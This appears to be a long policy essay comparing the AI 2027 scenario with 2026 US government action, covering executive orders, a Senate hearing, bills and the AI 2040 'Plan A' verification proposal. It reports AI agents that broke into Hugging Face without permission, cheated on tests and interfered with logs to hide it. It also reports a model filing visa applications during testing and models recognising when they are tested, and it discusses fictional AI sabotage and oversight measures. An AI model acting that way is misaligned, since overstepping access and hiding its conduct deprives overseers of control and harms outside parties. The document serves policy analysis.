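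These measures address the danger of hacking. CAISI, which had been testing models for safety since the Biden administration, has no role in the order. *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that officials made the centre take down an announcement of new testing agreements while they worked on the text, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Axios. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials added anything about loss of control.

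The order would have achieved little in the plot of AI 2027. A test of hacking ability would have flagged Agent-4 as powerful, but the OpenBrain committee needs to know Agent-4's goals to settle its disagreement. Like Krishnamoorthi's proposed rule, the order also depends on a release, so it would come too late for Agent-4.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed this voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice, regardless of what the order promised.

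Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The choice of that law suggests that officials were worried about who could use the models, since export controls do little about an AI that misbehaves inside its developer's own data centre. Still, the episode bears on the question Douthat put to Vance in 2025, whether the government was capable of a pause. Officials were able to take a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days using an existing law. They did not try to stop the company from training its next model, which would have been a much bigger step.

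### The accord and the SI Force

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the new term covers AI broadly. A Trump official who mentions super intelligence may therefore be talking about a chatbot, which makes official language an even poorer guide to what officials believe.

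On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

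The SI Force's first action came closest to addressing the forecasts' warning about control. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or "a failure to take responsibility".

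This time officials were worried about what an American AI had done, not just about who might use it. But the stray visa application was a loss of control only in the mild sense used in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because the company could find the model and stop it. Reporting rules work well for such failures but would work less well for Agent-4, which hides what it is doing.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report's subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The third subject could include the danger described in AI 2027. Sacks, who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated,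 co-chairs the council that will study whether people can control advanced AI. He moved there after giving up his post as AI adviser, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also describes a system that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build so that companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

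On 3 December the six companies accepted deadlines for their September promises. By 31 December each is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. But the promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

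An auditor could help with the problem in AI 2027 only if they had access to the company's unreleased models and enough independence to report bad news. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying because OpenBrain lets them question it directly. An auditor who only checked whether the company followed its own safety procedures would have passed OpenBrain for most of 2027.

None of these steps requires a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed such a requirement while the task force was at work. Without one, the government depends on what companies choose to share about the feedback loop that drives the scenario.

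### Sacks and Amodei's proposals

By September the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considered fears of AI harming people overblown and left safety to the developers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for something in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred to let product liability discipline companies and opposed requiring them to get government approval.

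Sacks gave an unusual answer to the question about slowing down. He said that a company with real fears could act on them without a law, rather than that America must never slow down because of China. The companies want a rule that binds everyone because any company that stops alone loses ground to competitors who carry on. Liability does not solve this problem for the worst cases. It gives a company good reason to prevent harm that a court could make it pay for, but the company would pay no more for a disaster that bankrupted it, or left no court to hear the case, than for a much smaller one.

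In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping rules for its own benefit. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, long before this plan.

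Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can, so the law might protect the leading firms. The waiting period is harder to explain that way, because it would restrict the company with the strongest model most. Even if Amodei is self-interested, he could still be right about the danger. Sacks calls the plan "capture", but to answer Amodei he would have to show that automated AI research is safe or that the rules would not help.

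The waiting period is the proposal that deals most directly with takeoff. It would delay a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because the company could keep using its older model and would lose only the extra speed of the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as normal and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company would make 153 days of normal progress instead of 225. It would need about 29 days at the new speed to make up the difference, so the wait would set it back by about a month.

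The delay grows as models improve in bigger jumps. With AI 2027's figures for Agent-3 and the superhuman researcher, 4 and 25, the same 90-day wait sets a developer back about 76 days, which is more than OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. An official worried about China would therefore see little harm in the rule now but much more during a takeoff, when the rule would matter most for keeping control. That objection would largely disappear if Chinese developers accepted the same wait, but the White House's response to Amodei did not depend on whether they might.

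### Explanations for the change

No order, speech or official account from these months is known to credit AI 2027. Mythos, a model that could find security flaws at great speed, explains the change in policy much better. The White House did little about the scenario's warnings for a year, then acted within weeks of seeing Mythos. It also gave the work to the Treasury and the cybersecurity agencies, as one would expect if officials feared for banks and power grids.

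Sacks's departure as AI adviser may have mattered too. He had left the post by early May, so the strongest opponent of oversight had less formal power when the order was taking shape, although he remained influential. Polls showed that voters were uneasy about AI, which may also have contributed. The September accord came only weeks after company leaders had called for a slowdown. It gave them a public role in safety but did not create the law that Amodei wanted.

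If the scenario influenced the White House, it most likely did so through Vance. He had read it, and in April 2026 he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models before the release of Mythos, according to Horizon Launchpad. Reading about an AI that takes over its developer's cybersecurity might have helped him see sooner why Mythos was dangerous. But anyone responsible for the country's banks would have asked about it too, and the public details of the meeting concern attacks by people using AI, a danger someone could take seriously even if they thought the rest of AI 2027 was fantasy.

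## Congress in autumn 2026: the lead author's testimony and the bills

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, the day after six AI companies signed the White House accord. He spoke mainly about automated AI research and did not mention the scenario. By early December, members of Congress had written several bills on the risk of losing control of AI, and one would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Legislators' most common reason for acting was that AI agents had recently escaped their makers' control.

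### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but they had no permission to enter another company's systems. METR investigated, and its president, Chris Painter, described the attack to the subcommittee. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

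In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic told the House China committee that nobody had yet seen AI attempt blackmail outside a test. An attack in July 2026 gave senators a real case of AI agents deceiving their makers and harming an outside company. In AI 2027, Agent-4 similarly hides its sabotage from its developer, OpenBrain. But the July agents were not designing their successors, so the attack is poor evidence about how quickly AI might improve itself.

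### What Kokotajlo told the senators

Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) opens with a race between two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said both plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and they are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent.

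That forecast soon went out of date. Six weeks after the hearing, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their November update, in which they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives some of the evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Marius Hobbhahn, who testified beside Kokotajlo, runs Apollo Research, which studies AI that deceives people. In May 2025, Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run three times as fast, and by April 2026, 52 times as fast. Claude was also leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

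Kokotajlo described the same future as AI 2027 without its characters or dates. He said that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face, and that a company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. That comes to a few hundred thousand agents, close to the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in the story. He compared people at the company to a board of directors whose staff are all AIs, and said they would depend on those AIs to explain what was going on.

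He gave three reasons why misaligned AI may soon be harder to detect. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests proves less. Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but he thought this was coming to an end. AI is also becoming better than people at hacking, so it may be able to erase evidence of its actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently had some safety training and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

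Kokotajlo asked first for transparency. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs, how much computing power they give to safety research, and information that would help outsiders predict how fast their AI will improve.

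He also asked the government to make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for it, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower their prices and do safety research.

Cutting the share of a company's computing power used for research from 50 to 10 per cent would leave it with a fifth of the computing power it now has for research. This would not stop the research, because companies keep adding chips. A company would return to its present level of research computing in about 18 months if its total computing power tripled every year, or about 28 months if the total doubled every year. The limit would have the most effect if AI took over the research, since in AI 2027 a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back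 Agent-4.

Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work as safety research. For example, a project that teaches a model to write safer code could be counted as safety research, but it may also make the model better at building AI. Kokotajlo's two requests therefore depend on each other, because nobody could enforce a limit on research without seeing how companies use their chips. He said that if the limit was working, progress towards automated research should visibly slow.

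### How he dealt with China

Kokotajlo did not mention China or a treaty in his prepared talk, although AI 2040 proposes a treaty. According to LaCasse, when he argued for requiring companies to spend less on improving AI, he said this would also slow China's progress.

Whether that is right matters a great deal to his proposal. The AI Futures Project's own forecast gave the leading American company 15 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and a single Chinese national project 10 per cent. If both used half of theirs for research, the American company would have one and a half to two times as much research computing power as the Chinese project. If the American company cut its research share to a tenth while China stayed at half, China would have about 2.5 to 3.3 times as much. A senator worried about China would have good reason to ask about this.

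Kokotajlo's answer has some support from people mainly worried about China. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. A country that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, because it runs out of better models to copy. But it can keep catching up until it runs out, and by then it may have learned enough to go on alone. Kokotajlo's argument therefore answers the fear that China would race far ahead during a short American slowdown better than it answers the fear that China would draw level.

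SE Gyges blames AI 2027 for encouraging readers to race by depicting a rivalry with China. Kokotajlo chose to leave China out of his Senate talk and described a race between American companies, but several senators talked about China anyway. That fits the view of Gyges's critics that people in Washington already had the idea of a race with China.

### What the senators took up

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the hearing with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses. Two of them, the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos, spoke mostly about liability and hacking. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to come.

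The table sorts the eight senators whose remarks appear in press reports of the hearing, using the same rule as for the House China committee in June 2025. The remarks come from Liu, LaCasse and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Reporters choose the most striking lines, so the table is a rougher guide than the June count.

| Senator | Party and state | Reading | Deciding remarks |
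|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | Control | Makers should pay when their agents do damage |
| Andy Kim | Democrat, New Jersey | Control | Companies may not report many agent incidents |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat, Connecticut | Control | Federal tests for risks that include loss of control |
| Ruben Gallego | Democrat, Arizona | Control | Rogue agents in China; AI reasoning nobody can read |
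| Gary Peters | Democrat, Michigan | Competition | Disadvantage if America slows and China does not |
| Joni Ernst | Republican, Iowa | Competition | China would not pause |
| Rick Scott | Republican, Florida | Competition | Need to stay competitive with the Chinese Communist Party |
| Ashley Moody | Republican, Florida | Other | Fraud, harm to children, reporting of incidents |

Four of the eight senators voiced the control warning and three the competition message. In June 2025, four of fourteen voiced the control warning and eleven the competition message. The comparison overstates the change, because the June hearing was about competition with China and this one was about rogue AI. Remarks about China are more informative at this hearing than warnings about control, because senators had to bring up China themselves. A looser rule would count Peters under both, because he said policymakers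 were "between a rock and a hard place", which implies that going fast is dangerous too.

Vance had asked in Rome whether China would pause. Ernst was firmer, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". She took the danger seriously and wanted stronger safeguards, but she ruled out a pause because she predicted that Beijing would not join one.

Gallego questioned that prediction, asking why a country that "has severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. If he is right, China has its own reason to be careful, as the General Secretary does in AI 2027. It might still fail, since China's leaders in the story want to control their AI and cannot. But an agreement is easier to imagine if Beijing also fears losing control, and Gallego came closer to saying so than anyone else in the press reports.

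He then asked Hobbhahn how far away AI was from communicating in a form people can no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months", Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and nobody had a reliable way to monitor such a system. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains control partly by forcing its AI to reason in readable English.

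Hawley kept returning to liability. He was unsure that AI would wipe out humanity, according to LaCasse, and he wanted to treat AI agents as products whose makers pay for the harm they cause. A viewer who commented on the published talk recalled Kokotajlo saying that liability was necessary but not enough, because the companies have so much to gain from reaching AGI first.

Hawley also rejected the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. He said they should not write their own rules, and he objected to "them colluding any further". Companies that fear losing ground to each other can agree to slow down together, or a law can require them all to slow down. Hawley ruled out an agreement, so anyone who shares both his distrust of the companies and Kokotajlo's worry about automated research needs Congress to pass a law.

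### Bills on automated research and loss of control

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the most sweeping proposal in early September. According to Casar's summary in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, the bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to monitor powerful AI throughout its development. It would also have the United States seek international agreements like the Cold War ones on nuclear weapons.

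Casar defined superintelligence as AI that people can't control or turn off, whereas the usual definition is based on how capable the AI is. Under Casar's definition, the ban might not cover Safer-4, the superintelligence that obeys its makers in the slowdown ending. The ban would also be hard to apply in advance, because companies will say they would never lose control of an AI, and one that does will find out too late. Enforcement would therefore have to rely mostly on monitoring during development.

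Casar's call for international agreements is unusual among legislators. Officials who cite China as a reason not to pause often say no more about it, but Casar treats China's participation as something American diplomats could try to obtain.

Three more detailed bills had been proposed by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

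The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to addressing the danger in AI 2027. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. These tests would have covered the scenario's Agent-4, which OpenBrain never releases. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

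The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Much would depend on what counts as meaningful oversight. Kokotajlo quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. A company could have a person approve every experiment based on an AI-written summary. It would have human oversight on paper but still be close to the all-AI company that Kokotajlo warned the senators about.

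Timing is a larger problem. Officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the draft became law, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed it in the week it appeared, those measures would not have begun until June 2028. By then, superhuman AI researchers would have existed for at least five months if the scenario team's latest forecast is right. In both of the scenario's endings, superintelligence arrives before June 2028.

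Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in practice. Independent organisations would test the models. Because the licence is tied to release, it would not cover an AI that a company keeps for its own research. The AGI Safety Act that Raja Krishnamoorthi described in 2025 has the same weakness.

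The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, helped lead an earlier version but has not formally joined the new one.

Hawley was behind two other bills. One, with Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and damage to civil liberties or jobs. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hacked someone. The testing bill might produce evidence useful for other laws. The Accountability Act would punish a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but it would not restrict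 a company whose AI was quietly designing a misaligned successor and had not yet harmed anyone.

The table sets these bills beside the two main ones on chips.

| Measure | Sponsors | Effect on automated research or loss of control | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Bans AI that people cannot control; monitors development | Announced in early September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Could limit the pace of research and require human oversight | Discussion draft, December |
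| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Licence before release | Introduced by 4 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent checks; power to block dangerous models | Revised version by 4 December |
| Testing bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Federal tests for loss of control | Sponsors seeking a vote in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Penalties after an agent hacks someone | Planned in September |
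| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast | None in the United States; oversight of chip exports | Not law in June |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | None in the United States; American buyers come first | Not law in June |

### Chips and the race with China

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. It would give Congress oversight of chip exports and block hostile armed forces from obtaining AI that could help them build or use weapons, while speeding up exports to allies. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had introduced the GAIN AI Act a month earlier. It would stop exports of advanced chips to countries under an arms embargo, including China, while American companies still wanted to buy them. Sales could resume if chipmakers caught up with American demand, so the restriction depends more on a shortage than on a judgment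 about danger.

Banks and Mast explained their reasons at a think-tank event on 25 June 2026. Banks compared chip sales to giving an enemy your best weapons in a war (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*, 2026). Mast said AI could create a superhero or a supervillain, and that America was the superhero and China the supervillain.

This is an unusually pure version of the competition message. For Mast, the danger is who owns the AI. He and Banks also called the race "indefinite", which fits poorly with AI 2027, where one side or the AIs themselves win within a few years. If they had taken the competition message from the scenario, we would expect them to talk about a deadline. Instead, they seem to see AI as one more technology in a long rivalry.

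Other legislators had talked the same way earlier that month. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a hearing on 11 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, at which both parties supported keeping America's lead.

The attack did not weaken the concern about China. The House committees' November report recommends building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, finding out where people use the Chinese ones, and punishing companies that extract abilities from American AI. One finding is that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss, much as senators had heard about American models in September.

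In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, and Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", as Hashim and colleagues reported. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) says that Congress was considering tighter controls in its annual defence bill that week. The defence bill matters because Congress passes one every year, while any separate bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

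Chip controls would not directly restrain an American company that automates its research, but they could make an American slowdown less risky by keeping China from catching up in the meantime. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for both on 7 December. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced AI models, building data centres and selling chips to China.

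Slotkin's combination addresses both messages. It doesn't need China's consent, so it avoids Ernst's objection that China would never agree. But her pause on data centres works against the rest of it. In the slowdown ending, America can stop for a while without falling behind because it has far more computing power than China. A country that stopped building data centres would gradually lose that advantage, unless the chip ban held China back just as much.

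No member of the House China committee proposed an American slowdown in June 2025. Eighteen months later, a senator was calling for a pause, and three representatives had drafted a bill that could limit the pace of research.

### Leaders who held back

Neither party's leaders had put any of this to a vote when the Hugging Face attack became a national issue. Irwin (2026) found in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were busy with other things in the first week of September. The Senate was in recess until the 14th. The day after it returned, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

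The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, joined Trump on 29 September at the closed-door meeting with AI executives where the White House announced its voluntary accord. Roll Call contrasted Hawley's call for new rules with the view of Trump and other Republicans, who wanted to hold back on regulation to compete with China. A leader who holds that view can treat every delay in regulation as a gain in the race. Hawley's allies cannot easily reply that the companies are asking for rules, because Hawley distrusts the companies for asking.

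Slotkin told Popli that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. That improves the prospects of the Democratic bills, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Some Republicans were looking for a middle way. In a December op-ed, Nathaniel Moran, who had asked about automated AI research in June 2025, argued that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Transformer, which published the op-ed, also ran a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. Moran was still arguing for both safeguards and speed, and by then he had an electoral reason to do so.

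### Did the scenario lead to the bills?

Casar said he was worried because every few days there was more news of AI companies admitting that their models "have escaped human control or defied human orders", and Congress and the President had done almost nothing. He did not mention AI 2027. In press reports of the September hearing, the senators don't mention it either, even though the scenario's lead author was testifying.

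Hawley relied on the same recent events. When he began investigating OpenAI, he wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on" at Hugging Face (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He called decisions by OpenAI's leaders reckless and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) connects these inquiries to a growing fear in Washington that AI could escape human control.

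In the same few weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence without dealing properly with the risks. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) calls the resignation the latest catalyst for lawmakers' demands that Congress act. Sanders also arranged a private briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) names planned speakers including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

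AI company leaders then called for a slowdown themselves. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats their commitments as new on 14 September. Sanders and Casar had already announced their ban by 4 September, so the commitments probably did not prompt it. They are much more likely to have influenced the SAFE draft, which limits the pace of research.

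Judging by the dates, the Hugging Face attack did not cause everything either. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in 2025, and Moran's bills on incidents and shutting down dangerous AI came out by July 2026. Mast and Banks introduced their chip bills in late 2025, when the race with China already had plenty of support in Congress. The attack seems to have made many legislators want to be seen acting on an issue that already interested a few.

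The attack by rogue agents can explain only some parts of the new bills. It is a good reason to make developers pay for damage, report incidents or test their models, but it is not by itself a reason to limit how fast AI improves, since the agents were not improving AI. Anyone who wants such a limit also needs an argument that AI could soon take over its own development and that people might not keep up. AI 2027 makes that argument at length, so the SAFE draft's limits on pace are the part of the bills it most likely influenced.

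But the drafters could have found the same argument in several places by December 2026. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had both presented it to the Senate, and Hobbhahn had also asked for evaluators inside AI companies. Coxon had made a version of it when he resigned. Dario Amodei had proposed evaluators inside companies and a wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The draft's power to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" resembles Kokotajlo's request to cut the computing power companies use for research, and the draft appeared two months after he testified. His testimony may have influenced it, but he had borrowed the phrase "pace the frontier" from the companies' leaders.

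Hawley's invitation to Kokotajlo is better evidence, because it shows that a subcommittee chairman thought he was worth hearing. AI 2027 had made Kokotajlo, its lead author, well known and may have helped him get the invitation. But Hawley took most of his argument at the hearing from the news. He argued for liability, which addresses the harm that agents have already done, and doubted that AI would go as far as it does in the scenario's race ending.

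## AI 2040: the authors' answer to the question about China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which China does agree to slow down. Its deal with the United States, which the team calls "Plan A", delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts the median date for superintelligence at 2030 if nobody intervenes. Scott Alexander wrote less of this scenario than of AI 2027 and did not sign it as a co-author. His summary, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), explains that the scenario has America make only good decisions, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. The story is therefore meant to portray China believably, even though it idealizes America's conduct.

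By 2028 in the story, AI is the main issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | None |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but keeps its lead | None |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, for example by sabotage | None |
| A | Develops AI cautiously for about a decade | Verified slowdown |
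| S | Shuts down AI development | Shutdown |

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 resembles Plan C, because OpenBrain uses up its lead on safety work and then races again. The team wrote a short scenario for each of the three plans without a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, that talks with China fail in all three because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Officials who question whether China would comply with a deal seldom mention that China would have the same doubt about the United States.

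### What the deal would limit

Plan A would ban the rapid self-improvement that drives AI 2027, but not AI development as a whole. In 2029 both countries stop training new models for about six months while they set up monitoring. Existing data centres can keep serving customers once engineers have limited the connections between their chips, which makes training a large model there very inefficient. After the pause, companies do research and training only in new data centres that are open to foreign inspectors.

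AI then improves each year until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts, and both countries pause development again. Companies use this AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue.

Alexander describes a shared ceiling on AI's abilities that both governments raise at the same time. Kokotajlo describes a looser arrangement in which each country regulates its own companies and complains, bargains or threatens when it sees something alarming in the other's research. He is frustrated by critics who think the plan would create a global regulator.

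Companies would have to publish their research, so each country could see the other's. Conversations with customers would stay private, but anyone could see how a company trains its models and what is happening in its research data centres. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditors would be enough. He disagreed because a company can mislead a few officials or wait until they leave. He thought rival companies and foreign governments reading live records would notice a dangerous experiment almost at once.

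This rule would also give American algorithms to China. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets most of them, so he doesn't see this as much of a concession. He also wants companies in several countries to catch up, so that no single company or government controls all the most powerful AI. An official who mainly fears a Chinese lead might accept this, but one who wants America to stay far ahead would have to give up that aim.

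### How each country would check the other

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, diplomats discuss inspections and monitoring devices, but neither the American nor the Chinese government acts. Plan A describes what the two governments might have done, starting with the supply of new chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and the few factories that make them are mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they comply.

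The two governments would also have to find the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would help trace others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would move these to licensed sites, where inspectors from both sides would check that the monitoring devices were working.

Nobody has built these devices on the necessary scale, and Astral Codex Ten puts them one to two years away. Kokotajlo says the deal could begin without them. Inspectors could visit the data centres and touch the chips to confirm that they are cold and switched off, though the chips would generate no revenue in the meantime. He expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later monitoring to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

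*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by the Oxford Martin School, supports the technical part of this. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Whether they would make that effort is a political question.

Smuggling could ruin a deal that both governments wanted. If smugglers have brought so many chips into China that the Chinese government has lost track of them, its leaders could not prove they were complying, and Americans would suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. The AI Futures Project had earlier advised hawks simply to enforce them. The chip bills in Congress could help or hinder a future agreement, depending largely on how well officials enforce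 them.

Players in the role-play exercises for AI 2027 came up with a more exotic way to verify a treaty. Kokotajlo recalled in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that they used advanced AI to design a reliable lie detector, so that each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking the treaty. Plan A does not need a lie detector, because inspectors can count chips.

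### What happens if one side cheats

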